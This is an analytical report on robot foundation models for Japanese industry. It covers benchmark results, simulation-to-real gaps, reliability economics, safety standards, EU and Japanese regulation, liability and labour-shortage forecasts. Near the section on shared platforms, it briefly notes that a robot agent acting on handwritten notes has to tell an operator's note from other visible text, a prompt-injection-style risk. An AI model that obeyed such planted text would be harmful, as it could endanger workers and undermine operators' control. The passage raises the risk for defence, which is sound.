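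Nvidia has less evidence from real robots. On 30 May 2026 its Cosmos 3 policy led RoboArena, a ranking based on trials with real robot arms, with a score of 1,870. The score came from only 20 comparisons and had a standard deviation of 122, so its 85-point lead over the Chinese model Spirit v1.6 was weak evidence that Cosmos 3 was better. Spirit overtook it within two days, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*.

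Nvidia tested its first GR00T foundation model on a real GR-1 humanoid robot. *GR00T N1* (2025) reports an average success rate of 76.8%, compared with 46.4% for Diffusion Policy, an older method that also learns tasks from recorded demonstrations. With only a tenth of the recordings, the rates were 42.6% and 10.2%. With all the recordings, GR00T's advantage was smallest on industrial tasks, where it succeeded 70% of the time and Diffusion Policy 61%. A factory willing to make plenty of recordings for one job might therefore gain little from a foundation model of that generation.

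Nvidia (2026) described a later version, GR00T N1.7, as "factory-floor ready". The explanation that follows is about its commercial licence, which lets companies use the model in production but doesn't show that it works there. Nvidia's guide to the model lists improvements over its predecessor, such as 61% on one test, but gives no success rates on a real robot. If the 61% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 10% to 16%. GR00T 2 did far better in November, but Nvidia ran those tests too.

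### Tests by other people

RoboArena is the largest public comparison of general robot policies on real arms. In its first round, seven universities tested seven policies on identical Franka arms (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, *RoboArena*, 2025). For each comparison, an evaluator arranged some objects, wrote an instruction and ran two policies in turn without knowing which was which. The evaluator then scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and chose the better one. After each of the 612 comparisons, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 runs. By 17 July 2026, the project's data covered 10,783 runs, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026).

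This method covers far more rooms and tasks than a single laboratory could. Its rankings also matched the exhaustive results better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. But a factory manager can't work out from a score of 1,870 how many brackets a robot would drop. Nvidia employees are among the project's authors, so it isn't fully independent of the company.

RoboArena's organisers have also found evidence of manipulation and changed their procedures, Pertsch reported in June 2026 in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*. According to the blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams volunteered to judge policies but often didn't complete their assigned comparisons. A team that could recognise its own policy could drop comparisons it was losing.

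The most relevant test for the mixed bin is *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), from Positronic Robotics. A Franka arm moved wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. Arkhangelskiy trained four models on the same 449 recordings, about 13 hours in total, using each developer's standard settings. Software chose the next model at random, and the operator didn't know which one was running. An item counted as a success once it was in the second bin. The analysis covered about 995 runs, including 396 in which a person steered the same arm by remote control.

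| Who controlled the arm | Average time per item | Runs that needed a safety stop |
|---|---|---|
| A person, by remote control | 10.5 seconds | Not given |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.2 seconds | 4.2% |
| π0.5 | 77.7 seconds | 4.2% |
| ACT, an older method | 100.9 seconds | 2.0% |
| SmolVLA, a small open model | 165.8 seconds | 18.6% |

Each lost item counts as four minutes in the averages, so they reflect both slowness and failure. The best models took about seven times as long as the person using the same arm and gripper, so the hardware wasn't the main problem. Arkhangelskiy puts the ordinary human pace at about 2.7 seconds an item, presumably for someone working by hand.

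The test was easy in that the models had trained on all four kinds of object, but harsh because a team preparing a real production line would tune its model carefully. GR00T's completion rate also changed by 22 percentage points when the camera and a bin changed sides, which was more than the gap between the two leading models. A factory that moves a camera should therefore test the whole cell again.

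New objects are a bigger difficulty. Hickok trained nine policies on 48 household objects and tested them in simulation with the SO-101, a hobby arm whose parts cost about 120 to 150 dollars. InternW0-Δ, one of the two best, succeeded 72% of the time at putting a familiar object next to another, but only 18% of the time with kinds of object it hadn't seen in training. The success rates of the six strongest policies fell by 30 to 43 percentage points overall. The policies also struggled to turn an object to fit a narrow gap, which factory assembly often requires, and none succeeded more than 17% of the time.

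Hickok got much better results from an agent that combined a general language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, with one of the learned policies. The language model wrote code to find the objects and plan the placement, and the policy did the grasping. The agent's success rate fell only from 85% with familiar objects to 80% with new kinds, and it solved 75% of the tasks that needed turning. This supports using general models to plan for a faster policy.

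### Robots at work

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviews deployments and demonstrations for the research group Epoch AI. The table also includes a packing robot from the American start-up Ultra, which runs π0.6, a later model from Physical Intelligence (2026).

| Job | Robot | Reliability | Speed | Stage in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and storing varied goods | Amazon's Vulcan | Over 99%, possibly 99.9% | Close to a person's | In production |
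| Unloading heavy boxes | Boston Dynamics' Stretch | Over 99%, possibly 99.9% | Apparently faster than a person | In production |
| Packing online orders | Ultra's robot with π0.6 | 96.4% autonomous over one full shift | At most 175 items an hour | Working for customers |
| Sorting parcels | Figure's humanoid | About 95% in a one-hour demonstration | A quarter of a person's | Laboratory |
| Plugging connectors into battery packs | Humanoids at the Chinese battery maker CATL | 99%, according to CATL | Human speed, according to CATL | In use |
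| Assembling furniture | A research robot at Berkeley | Not given | Not given | Early research |

The warehouse reliability figures come from interviews with roboticists rather than published logs. Amazon also designed the workplace around Vulcan, which works in an area without people and calls for help when it can't handle an item. Rivière and Denain describe these jobs as simple ones that purpose-built systems already do well. The warehouse results are good evidence that robots can handle varied goods, but weak evidence that a general model like GR00T works well.

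Ultra's result is more relevant to general models. The robot packs real orders, and remote staff step in when it gets stuck. If 96.4% is a share of working time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. One person could then in theory look after more than 20 robots, but the practical number would be far lower because several would sometimes need help at once. Ultra chose which shift to publish, so an average over a month would be more convincing.

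CATL's claim is perhaps the most interesting for manufacturers. Its connectors are on flexible cables, which twist and sag as the robot moves them. In a laboratory, another robot inserted four kinds of rigid connector with 100% success but took 27 seconds for each. If CATL's robots match human speed with 99% success, factories may be able to automate more assembly than the academic tests suggest.

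The industrial evidence covers picking, packing, sorting and unloading fairly well, but plugging in connectors only a little. There is little industrial evidence yet that learned policies can use tools or assemble a whole product. The main benchmarks also used Franka arms or hobby arms, so a buyer of a Fanuc or Yaskawa robot would have to repeat the tests on that robot.

### Does simulation predict the real result?

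Nvidia wants manufacturers to train and test robots in simulation, and Hickok's study is a good check on that approach. Five systems trained without real recordings from the test setup attempted the same 45 arrangements of objects, first in a simulator built with Nvidia's Isaac Lab and then on a real SO-101 robot arm in an unfamiliar room.

| System | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Difference |
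|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 points |
| Galaxea 0.5 alone | 67% | 53% | 13 points |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 points |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 points |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 9 points |

The simulator ranked all five policies correctly, which had a 1 in 120 chance of happening by luck. The order of the last two is less certain, because π0.5 beat MolmoAct2 by only one success on the real arm. An engineer could reasonably use such a simulator to choose between policies, but not to promise a customer a success rate. No single correction would fix the scores, because GR00T's success rate fell by more than half and Galaxea's by only a fifth.

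Some of the difference came from incorrect weights and sizes in the simulation. The real plastic bin was lighter than the simulated one, so the arm knocked it out of place more often, and many simulated objects were smaller than the real ones. A manufacturer could avoid these errors by weighing and measuring its parts, although friction and gripper wear are harder to simulate.

Other studies that Hickok reviews show that the accuracy of simulated tests depends heavily on the simulator. In one, simulated results had a correlation of 0.90 with real results when the scenes were carefully built, but only 0.51 with a default reconstruction. Another team compared SIMPLER, a well-known set of simulated tests, with 1,115 new real runs and found that it ranked five policies poorly. Released world models, when used to evaluate policies, often predict success for attempts that actually failed. This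 is a serious problem for anyone who wants to test a policy inside Cosmos, because the test is meant to find those failures.

The evidence for training on synthetic data is stronger. The four learned policies in Hickok's comparison trained for these tasks only on simulated demonstrations, and the best succeeded in 53% of its attempts on the real arm. Hickok also cites MolmoB0T, which had a 79.2% success rate at picking up and placing real objects without training on any real demonstrations. Nvidia added generated videos of robots to the training data for GR00T N1.5, which succeeded in 38.3% of attempts at 12 new kinds of action, compared with 13.1% for N1. Nvidia also made other changes between the two versions, so the videos may not account for the whole improvement.

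None of this shows that synthetic data can fully replace recordings. Hickok trained one GR00T N1.6 policy on real demonstrations and another on simulated ones, and tested each in its own setting. The policy trained on real demonstrations succeeded in 61% of 906 runs and the one trained on simulated demonstrations in 45%. However, the second policy had only half as much data, so the comparison isn't fair.

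### Why 99% may not be enough

Suppose the cell with the mixed bin runs 20 hours a day and handles one part every 30 seconds, or 2,400 a day. At 99% success it fails 24 times a day, and at 99.9% it fails 2.4 times. Whether it pays depends on what happens next:

daily gain = S − N(1 − p)C

S is the cell's daily savings before any failures, N is the number of cycles, p is the success rate, and C is the average cost of a failure, including recovery and lost output. The table assumes S is 30,000 yen and each failure stops the cell for five minutes.

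| Success rate | Failures a day | Time lost | Cost per failure at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 240 | 20 hours | 125 yen |
| 95% | 120 | 10 hours | 250 yen |
| 99% | 24 | 2 hours | 1,250 yen |
| 99.9% | 2.4 | 12 minutes | 12,500 yen |

If a remote operator can fix a failed pick for 50 yen, failures cost a cell that succeeds on 99% of picks 1,200 yen a day. If each failure jams the next machine and costs 5,000 yen, the same cell makes a net loss of 90,000 yen a day, while one that succeeds on 99.9% still gains 18,000 yen. This is why Ultra can run a business with a robot that needs help for 3.6% of its shift, while a car factory probably couldn't.

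A robot's ability to recover from a failed attempt can matter more than its success rate on the first. If each attempt succeeds 90% of the time and the robot may try three times, it will fail on only one part in 1,000 (0.1³ = 0.001). This assumes the attempts are independent, which is optimistic because an awkwardly placed part can cause all three to fail. Even so, a buyer should ask how often a person has to step in, as well as how often the gripper misses.

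Most published trials are far too small to establish a 99.9% success rate. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 well-known papers and found that 10 to 20 attempts per condition was typical. Even 20 successes in 20 attempts show, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is above 86%. Showing 99.9% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 cycles without a failure, which this cell would complete in little more than a day. A factory can therefore measure reliability quickly if the supplier agrees to a trial on the real line.

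The models in PhAIL would have failed on speed alone. At 77 seconds an item, the cell would handle about 930 parts in 20 hours instead of 2,400.

Conventional software is still a strong alternative to learned models, as the prepared grips at Mercedes-Benz showed. On Nvidia's RoboLab leaderboard, a system called Cosmic completed 42.3% of the simulated tasks, compared with 36.8% for the Cosmos 3 Nano policy. Cosmic uses learned models within an explicit planner, which works out the sequence of actions and the path. It needs about a quarter as much graphics memory as the Cosmos policy. But it also uses a depth camera, which the Cosmos policy doesn't, so some of its advantage may come from better information.

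Rivière and Denain expect purpose-built automation to beat a robot that has learned only one job. A learned policy is easier to justify when parts change so often that preparing grips and fixtures for them costs more than the policy's failures.

### How fast are the models improving?

Optimists reply that such comparisons go out of date within months, and they have good evidence. RoboLab's leaderboard gives a consistent series, since every model attempts the same 120 tasks:

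| Model | When it appeared | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 2024 | 5.0% |
| π0.5 | 2025 | 28.0% |
| Cosmos 3 Nano policy | June 2026 | 36.8% |
| AMP1 | On the leaderboard by early December 2026 | 86.0% |

Between June and December, the best listed failure rate fell from 63.2% to 14.0%, a factor of about 4.5. At that pace, reaching 1%, a further factor of 14, would take a little under a year. This projection is very rough because AMP1 is an agent built around a language model rather than a single policy, and such a change of method may not happen again. The last few failures may also be harder to remove than the first.

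Some evidence also comes from paid work by Weave, an American start-up that uses Physical Intelligence's models to fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to the model's general training, people had to step in half as often, and repeated missed grasps fell by 42%. A conventional robot doesn't improve in this way unless an engineer reprograms it. If manufacturers collect and share data on their robots' failures, the robots could improve faster than the academic tests suggest.

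The best agents are still expensive and slow for a busy production line. Hickok's agent with GPT-6.1 Sol cost 14.68 dollars in computing for 60 tasks, or about 24 cents each. At 2,400 cycles a day, it would cost 587 dollars a day. A cheaper language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, would cost about 56 dollars a day but succeeded in only 65% of the tasks, compared with 85% for Sol. On the real arm, a typical attempt took 197 seconds with Sol and 38 seconds with the learned policy alone. At 197 seconds per part, the cell would handle about 365 parts in 20 hours.

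Prices and delays are likely to fall, and an agent could save the code it writes for one bracket and reuse it for the next thousand. For now, the agents suit small, non-urgent batches of work, such as preparing kits of parts for a repair workshop.

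## What are the safety and security risks, and who answers for them?

A robot arm can kill a worker it hits, whereas a dropped bracket only delays a factory by a few minutes. The usual precaution is a separate, certified system that stops the robot if it moves too fast or a person comes too close, whatever the learned policy commands. This works well against collisions, but much less well when the danger comes from what the robot is holding. If somebody gets hurt in Japan, the employer, the integrator and the robot maker are most likely to pay. It is still unclear how much the supplier of an open model would owe.

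### Fences, limits and stops

The simplest protection is a fence with a switch on the gate that stops the robot when somebody opens it. Where people and robots share a space, engineers limit the arm's speed and force, or install a laser scanner that stops the arm as a person approaches. Before the cell goes into use, the integrator assesses the risks of each task, including cleaning and clearing jams. This means working out how somebody could get hurt, how badly and how likely it is, then changing the design or adding protection until the remaining risk is acceptable.

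The parts that stop the robot must be far more dependable than the rest. Japan's AI Safety Institute (2026), in its guide *AIロボティクスに関するセーフティ評価観点ガイド*, says the basic principle is to keep everything a safety function depends on separate from other systems. The IEC 61508 standard sets levels of reliability, and at the level industrial robots commonly need, a safety function must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

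A learned policy would struggle to come close to this. If only one in a million of its movements were dangerous, a robot making 15 movements a second would make a dangerous one every 18.5 hours on average.

The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was revised in 2025. Part 1 is for robot makers and Part 2 for integrators, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025). Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few in the 2011 edition. Part 1 also adds requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety, according to the American standards body ANSI. Most industrial robots fall into Class II, which has stricter requirements than Class I, the class for slower, weaker arms, according to IDEC, a maker of safety equipment.

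IDEC explains that under the new edition, only an application can count as "collaborative", and an application includes the robot, its gripper, the workpieces and the task program. An arm that can safely carry sponges beside a worker may therefore need a fence if it carries knives.

### Why a learned policy is hard to assess

According to Kageyama, Huang argued in Tokyo that physical AI suits Japan because robots that move independently could be dangerous and the country has a reputation for quality. Careful manufacturing makes motors and brakes more dependable, but it doesn't help predict how a robot controlled by a neural network will move next.

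An engineer can check a taught robot by running the whole program slowly and watching every position the arm will reach. Nvidia's Cosmos policy instead produces each set of movements as 256 numbers. Even if each number could take only ten values, there would be 10²⁵⁶ possible outputs. Engineers can test only a tiny sample, and the worst movement may come from a scene nobody thought to test.

Updates add to the problem. If a policy counts as the task program, which seems the natural reading of the new ISO definition, retraining it changes the application the integrator assessed. After a policy is retrained to handle a new bracket, the robot may also move differently with the old ones. But repeating the whole assessment after every update would remove much of the benefit of a robot that improves with use.

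Engineers can avoid most of this work by assessing the safety system's limits on speed, force and position instead of the robot's movements. They assume the policy might command anything, and ask whether the robot could hurt someone within those limits. If it couldn't, they can change the policy without repeating that part of the assessment.

### Where a certified safety layer works

A certified safety controller runs alongside the ordinary robot controller. It checks the arm's position and speed against fixed limits, which the policy cannot change, and stops the arm if it exceeds any of them. It also receives signals from the emergency stop and from scanners that detect people.

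Suppose the mixed-bin cell has no fence, and after an update the policy swings the arm towards a worker who is walking up to it. The safety controller has to react while the two are still at least this far apart:

d = v(r + s) + ur + b

Here v is the person's walking speed, r is the time the system takes to react, s is the time the arm then takes to stop, u is the arm's speed, and b is how far the arm travels while braking. With a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, an arm speed of 1 metre a second and a braking distance of 0.15 metres,

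d = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres

Engineers would add a margin to the safety distance for sensor error and an outstretched hand. The calculation doesn't depend on why the arm moves, so the same distance protects people whichever version of the control policy is running. The AI Safety Institute cites a fatal accident at a South Korean produce distribution centre, where a robot mistook a man for a box and crushed him. A working system that enforces the safety distance should stop a robot despite such a mistake, unless someone has switched the system off for maintenance.

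Now suppose the robot picks up a bracket with a sharp, broken edge and presses it against the worker's hand with a force of 50 newtons, which is within the cell's limit. A padded gripper would spread that force over 400 square millimetres of skin, for a pressure of 0.125 newtons per square millimetre. An edge touching one square millimetre exerts a pressure of 50, far above the roughly 2 to 3 that ISO/TS 15066, the earlier specification for collaborative robots, allowed for a hand. The safety controller doesn't stop the arm, because the speed and the force are both normal.

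If the integrator knows which parts are sharp, a fence or a gripper that covers the edge solves the problem. Breakage is harder to plan for. In August 2026, a discussion group at a workshop of the research institute AIST gave the example of a plate that leaves a sharp edge when it breaks. The robot would have to recognise that edge to avoid it, so the worker's safety would again depend on a learned model. The group also pointed out that a robot can complete its task and still be unsafe, and that there is still no settled list of hazards for robots working around people in kitchens, homes and care.

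Standards bodies are still working out how to certify safety-related systems that use AI. The draft of ISO/IEC TS 22440 covers both conventional safeguards around an AI system and AI inside the safety function. According to the AI Safety Institute, the drafters are still debating how to be sure of the training data and the learning process.

Stopping a robot can also be dangerous. A two-legged robot may fall over when it loses power, and a care robot that stops halfway through lifting a patient leaves the patient suspended. The hospital deliveries that Fujitsu and Kawasaki plan avoid most of this danger because a wheeled robot can stand still without falling, although it could block an emergency exit.

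### Rules in Japan

Japan's binding workplace rules on robot safety fall mainly on the employer. Under the Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health, an employer must put up a fence or take equivalent measures wherever a running industrial robot could endanger workers, and must train the people who teach or inspect it. Robots with no motor above 80 watts are exempt. A 2013 labour ministry notice lets people work beside stronger robots without a fence if a risk assessment finds no danger, or if the maker and integrator followed ISO 10218 and documented that they did. The notice cites the 2011 edition of the standard.

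These duties apply whether an engineer programmed the robot's movements or a neural network generated them. But they cover only machines with a manipulator, so they probably don't apply to FORRO, Kawasaki's armless delivery robot.

Japan's AI law adds little that a regulator could enforce. It has no penalties, and essentially only one of its 28 articles is addressed to companies, according to One Asia Lawyers' *日本のAI法制* (2026). The government has promised to keep the law under review and, in its *AI Robotics Strategy*, plans to consider a safety certification system for AI robots.

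For now, the most specific official document is the AI Safety Institute's voluntary guide, published a week after Huang's visit. It covers collisions, including those that happen when people walk into a robot because they assume it will avoid them. It also covers psychological risks, such as a robot intimidating people, and social risks, such as loss of privacy. The guide deals with robots that use language models and image or speech recognition, but leaves vision-language-action models and robot foundation models to later editions. This is a serious gap because many of the robot control policies that companies now want to use in factories are models of these two types.

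Fujitsu, Kawasaki and Hitachi belong to the working group behind the guide, but Fanuc and Yaskawa aren't listed as members. The group tested its ideas on real machines, including a robot that took drinks from a café to a meeting room (Nakabo, 2026, *JAI-Trust ロボティクス分野の取り組み*). The evaluators raised problems that the original checklist had covered poorly, such as a robot interrupting the wrong meeting during a delivery, or colliding with something because its map no longer matches the building. For 2026 the group planned to look at industrial collaborative robots and security, which should make its advice more useful to factories.

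### Rules in Europe

Japanese companies that sell robots in Europe will have to comply with the EU Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. The regulation covers software, autonomous systems and cybersecurity as well as mechanical hazards, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). High-risk machinery needs an outside assessment, while manufacturers can assess lower-risk machines themselves, Baker McKenzie (2025) notes.

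The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, requires the European Commission to add detailed requirements for high-risk AI in machines to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers still have to assess risks using current technical standards and should take account of the latest science to avoid liability, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

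It is debatable whether a bin-picking policy would count as high-risk AI. Under the July regulation, an AI system meant only for automation or convenience doesn't perform a safety function. But the definition of a safety component also includes parts whose failure endangers people. A robot maker with a certified safety layer could reasonably argue that a failure of the policy endangers nobody, at least if the robot isn't handling sharp objects.

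A factory that retrains its robots' policies could become the legal manufacturer of its robot cell without meaning to. According to the certification company Nemko Digital, anyone who modifies a machine in a way its manufacturer didn't foresee, and so creates a new hazard or increases a risk, takes on the manufacturer's duties.

### When one fault stops every robot

Fujitsu wants its platform to guard against cyberattacks, system-wide stoppages and leaks. These risks grow as robots connect to more equipment, and the platform itself would connect a lot of equipment.

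On the production line with one arm from each of the three robot makers, separate controls would confine a software fault to one arm. If the Fanuc arm stopped picking, the other two would keep working until they ran out of parts. On a shared platform, one wrong entry for the table's position could misdirect all three arms, and a faulty update could reach every machine on the same night. Each arm might carry out its instructions correctly, in which case none of the makers' tests would find the fault.

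Suppose a hospital has ten delivery robots, each out of action 0.1% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten are down at once is effectively zero (0.001¹⁰). But if all ten depend on the same platform, and it is down 0.1% of the time, the hospital loses the whole fleet for almost nine hours a year, which is much harder for staff to cover than the loss of one robot.

An attacker could use the same connections deliberately. The AI Safety Institute cites research finding that weak authentication could have let outsiders take control of restaurant serving robots. Robots that accept ordinary language have another weakness. Fanuc's agent can act on a handwritten note, so its software has to distinguish an operator's note from any other text in view.

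The most important protection is to isolate the safety controller from the platform. Fujitsu's software may need to move an arm, but it shouldn't be able to raise the arm's speed limit or switch off a scanner. Each robot must also be able to pause or finish its job without the platform. Operators can test updates on one machine before installing them on the rest.

These measures do little to prevent leaks. Robots in a ward may record patients' faces and conversations, and the platform would handle their prescriptions. A hospital that keeps this data on its own computers also has to secure those computers itself. Deleting the recordings quickly would help protect privacy but make accidents harder to investigate.

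### Who pays for an injury?

Japan has few court decisions on accidents involving AI, and companies have given this as a reason for holding back. METI's *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026) therefore explains how existing law would probably apply, although courts don't have to follow it.

Under Article 709 of the Civil Code, an injured person must show that somebody could have foreseen the harm and failed in a duty to avoid it. Under the Product Liability Act, they must show that a product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. That Act covers physical goods, so it applies more easily to a robot sold with faulty software than to a model the factory downloaded separately. An injured employee can usually also claim workers' compensation without proving fault.

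Liability would probably depend on what each company controlled:

| Company | What it controls | When it would be most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Training, documentation and warnings | It knew of a danger that the others couldn't reasonably discover, and didn't warn them |
| Robot maker | The arm, controller and safety functions | The arm exceeded its limits or failed to stop |
| Integrator | The gripper, layout and risk assessment | The assessment missed a foreseeable hazard |
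| User, such as a factory | Training, maintenance and daily operation | It removed a guard or installed an untested update |

In the case of the sharp bracket, the robot maker has a good defence because the arm stayed within its limits. The integrator is likely to be liable if broken parts were foreseeable, and so is the factory if workers had already reported them. The model supplier is the hardest to hold liable, particularly if its licence warned against relying on the model for safety. Fujitsu could also be liable if its platform had sent the arm the wrong instruction.

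METI's study group didn't discuss cases in which the developer, provider and user are all separate companies, or those involving open-source AI. A factory that runs an adapted Cosmos model on a Fanuc arm, in a cell built by an integrator, could involve both. The guidance distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that can substitute for one, and it includes a hypothetical case about mobile robots. AI that controls bin picking seems closer to a substitute, since nobody approves each movement. Under an earlier draft, developers and providers were expected to take reasonably feasible safety measures and explain the system to users, according to the EU-Japan Centre's *Japanese policy and regulatory developments March 2026* (2026).

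The European Union is making it easier to sue software suppliers. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and member states must adopt it into national law by December 2026. The directive excludes free and open-source software only when it is supplied outside a commercial activity. Nvidia gives its models away partly to sell processors, so they may not qualify for the exclusion.

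The companies can agree in a contract how to share the cost, and probably should, because stopped production can cost far more than the original damage. Such a contract wouldn't take away an injured outsider's right to sue, and it would be hard to apply without good records. The AI Safety Institute recommends recording the model's output, the final command to the robot, the software version, any human intervention and the state of the safety systems. Investigators could then tell whether the model generated a dangerous movement, whether the safety controller should have stopped it, and who had installed the latest update.

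## Can these robots ease Japan's labour shortage and defend its market share?

By 2040, robots could do a good part of the carrying, loading and welding where Japan expects a shortage of workers, but much less of the care work and almost none of the driving. The well-known forecast of a shortage of 11 million workers leaves out most of what AI might do, and newer forecasts that include it range from rough balance to a large surplus of workers. Japanese companies still lead in industrial robot arms, but the government's 2040 goal is mainly about other kinds of robot, and Japanese companies are well behind American and Chinese ones outside the factory.

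### Where the 11 million comes from

Kageyama reported that the executives who met Huang in Tokyo hoped robots would relieve an acute labour shortage. In a 2024 post on Nvidia's blog, Madison Huang quoted a Japan Times (2023) report that Japan would be short of 11 million workers by 2040. The newspaper took the figure from a study by the Recruit Works Institute, which belongs to the recruitment company Recruit.

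Recruit Works Institute's *Future Predictions 2040 in Japan* estimates the demand for labour in each industry from its production, wages and working hours. For supply, it multiplies the official population forecast by the share of each sex and age group likely to work. Supply falls from 65.9 million people in 2022 to 57.7 million in 2040, while demand rises slightly to 68.7 million:

68.7 million − 57.7 million = 11.0 million

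About three-quarters of the gap comes from the falling supply of labour. The rest comes from higher demand, because old people need a lot of care, deliveries and medical treatment but mostly no longer work.

The model assumes that the economy hardly grows, and faster growth would widen the gap. It also relies on data from before 2019 and keeps the mix of occupations within each industry as it was in the 2020 census, so it can't reflect recent progress in AI. The shortfall of 11 million is best understood as work that nobody would do. In elderly care, for example, the institute expects that somebody who needs a service four days a week would get it on three.

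### Newer forecasts

Matsuoka and Hayakawa (2026), of the Nomura Research Institute, also estimate a shortage of about 11 million in 2040. Persol Research and Consulting and Chuo University expect a smaller shortage, equivalent to 3.84 million workers in 2035, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Labor Shortage Seen Expanding to 3.84 M. Workers in 2035*, compared with 6.8 million in the Recruit Works model for that year. A big difference is that they expect employment to grow to 71.2 million people, as more women, older people and foreigners take jobs. They still expect a shortage, partly because each person will work fewer hours.

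Immigration alone probably won't close the gap. The research arm of Japan's aid agency estimated that the country is on course to have 5.91 million foreign workers in 2040, almost a million fewer than it needs to meet its growth target (The Japan Times, 2024).

By contrast, the latest estimate from the industry ministry (METI), *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）と人材需給ミスマッチを踏まえた取組について* (2026), finds no large overall shortage in 2040, even though the number of people in work falls from 67.1 million to 63.0 million. AI, robots and better-trained workers make up for about 2 million people. But the estimate assumes that domestic investment grows by 4% a year to reach 200 trillion yen, a target the government shares with business. Without an active industrial policy, METI expects investment to grow by only 0.7%. The estimate is therefore closer to a target scenario than to a forecast.

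Even in this scenario, many people would have the wrong skills or live in the wrong place. METI expects a surplus of 4.4 million office workers and a shortage of 2.1 million production workers. Greater Tokyo would have a surplus of 1.9 million people, while Tohoku, in the north-east, would be short of 530,000 and Hokkaido 410,000. Automating office work in Tokyo would not help a factory in Hokkaido unless workers moved there.

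METI's figure for the surplus of office workers doubled in a year. In its first version, from 2025, the surplus was 2.14 million and the shortage of production workers was 2.81 million, according to China Daily (2025).

Dai-ichi Life Research Institute's *人口減少時代の未来設計図* (2026) projects that Japan would be 15.7 million workers short in 2050 without AI, but would have 13.4 million too many with both software and physical AI. The surplus assumes that companies automate everything they potentially could by 2050, which would be difficult for small care homes and building firms. The institute expects physical AI to reach only 5% of its potential by 2030 and half by 2040. *Recruit College Management* (2026) quotes another forecaster whose model projects a surplus of workers by 2040 once it includes AI agents and robots.

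The 11 million figure is a reasonable estimate of the labour shortage Japan would face if technology did not advance. It is a poor guide to how many robots the country needs, because much of the automation in the newer forecasts is office software.

### Which jobs could robots do?

The breakdown by occupation is more useful than the total. The table compares the Recruit Works Institute's figures with tasks the government aims to have robots doing by 2030 under its AI robot roadmap.

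| Occupation | Missing workers in 2040 | Share of demand | Robot tasks planned by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care workers | 580,000 | 25.3% | Serving meals, tidying rooms, recording data |
| Shop and sales staff | 1,089,000 | 24.8% | Restocking shelves, cleaning |
| Drivers, couriers and warehouse staff | 998,000 | 24.2% | Carrying, loading and stacking goods |
| Construction workers | 657,000 | 22.0% | Carrying materials, digging, levelling |
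| Doctors, nurses and other medical staff | 816,000 | 17.5% | None published by May 2026 |
| Factory workers | 1,124,000 | 13.3% | Welding, painting, moving and supplying parts |

Robots are a poor match for Japan's labour shortage because they are most capable in factories, where the shortage is smallest relative to demand. In care, the tasks planned for robots do not include washing residents, lifting them or keeping them company. The roadmap schedules "finger work", which needs dexterity and judgement, for after 2030. In factories, this includes assembly and preparing a line for a new product.

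The government's strategy doesn't directly cover self-driving vehicles, so its robots might load lorries but wouldn't drive them. Japan may not run short of transport workers anyway, since METI expects the transport and postal industry to have 260,000 more front-line workers than it needs.

METI also estimates how much automation would reduce demand for workers in particular jobs. It expects Japan to need 2.0 million people to carry goods in 2040, compared with 2.4 million without AI. If AI and robots improve faster, that number falls to 1.3 million. For nursing assistants and similar workers, the number falls from 620,000 without AI to 610,000, or to 520,000 with faster progress, which would still leave more than four-fifths of these care jobs to people.

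Cost is another obstacle, particularly for small companies. In 2025, a record 52 logistics companies went bankrupt because they couldn't find enough staff, according to the roadmap. Yet most companies in the industry are too small to justify an expensive system, and the volume of goods they handle varies too much. A later Recruit Works Institute report describes a similar difficulty in labour-intensive services, which struggle to replace people with machines. The institute gives this as the reason that Japanese companies short of workers no longer tend to be short of equipment too, as they did until about 2014.

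### What have robots done to jobs so far?

Earlier robots don't seem to have reduced employment in Japan. In *Robots and Employment*, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito studied shipments of industrial robots from 1978 to 2017. Prices fell at different rates for different kinds of robot. When welding robots became cheaper, for example, industries that did a lot of welding had a reason to buy more of them, whatever their hiring plans. The economists found that one more robot per 1,000 workers raised local employment by about 2.2%, probably because cheaper production let companies sell more and hire more people.

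Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka studied how robots affect staffing in nursing homes in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021). Good homes may be more likely to buy robots, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so the economists used regional differences in robot subsidies to estimate the effect. They found that robots led homes to employ more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, and made it easier to keep staff. Regular nurses' monthly wages fell, which the economists think is consistent with a lighter workload.

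This may reassure workers who fear losing their jobs to robots, but it is less helpful to a country short of workers. If a nursing home with robots hires more people, it has to find them somewhere, perhaps at another home nearby. Robots would still help if they kept carers from leaving the profession or let each one look after more residents. Both studies also cover machines from before robot foundation models, and robots that use these models may replace more of a person's work.

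### Would ten million robots be enough?

To have 10 million AI robots at work by 2040, Japan would have to install about 714,000 a year from 2027. That is more than the number of industrial robots installed in factories worldwide in 2025, and almost 20 times the number installed in Japan. The comparison is a little unfair because many of the 10 million would be simpler machines for cleaning or delivery, but the target is still extremely ambitious.

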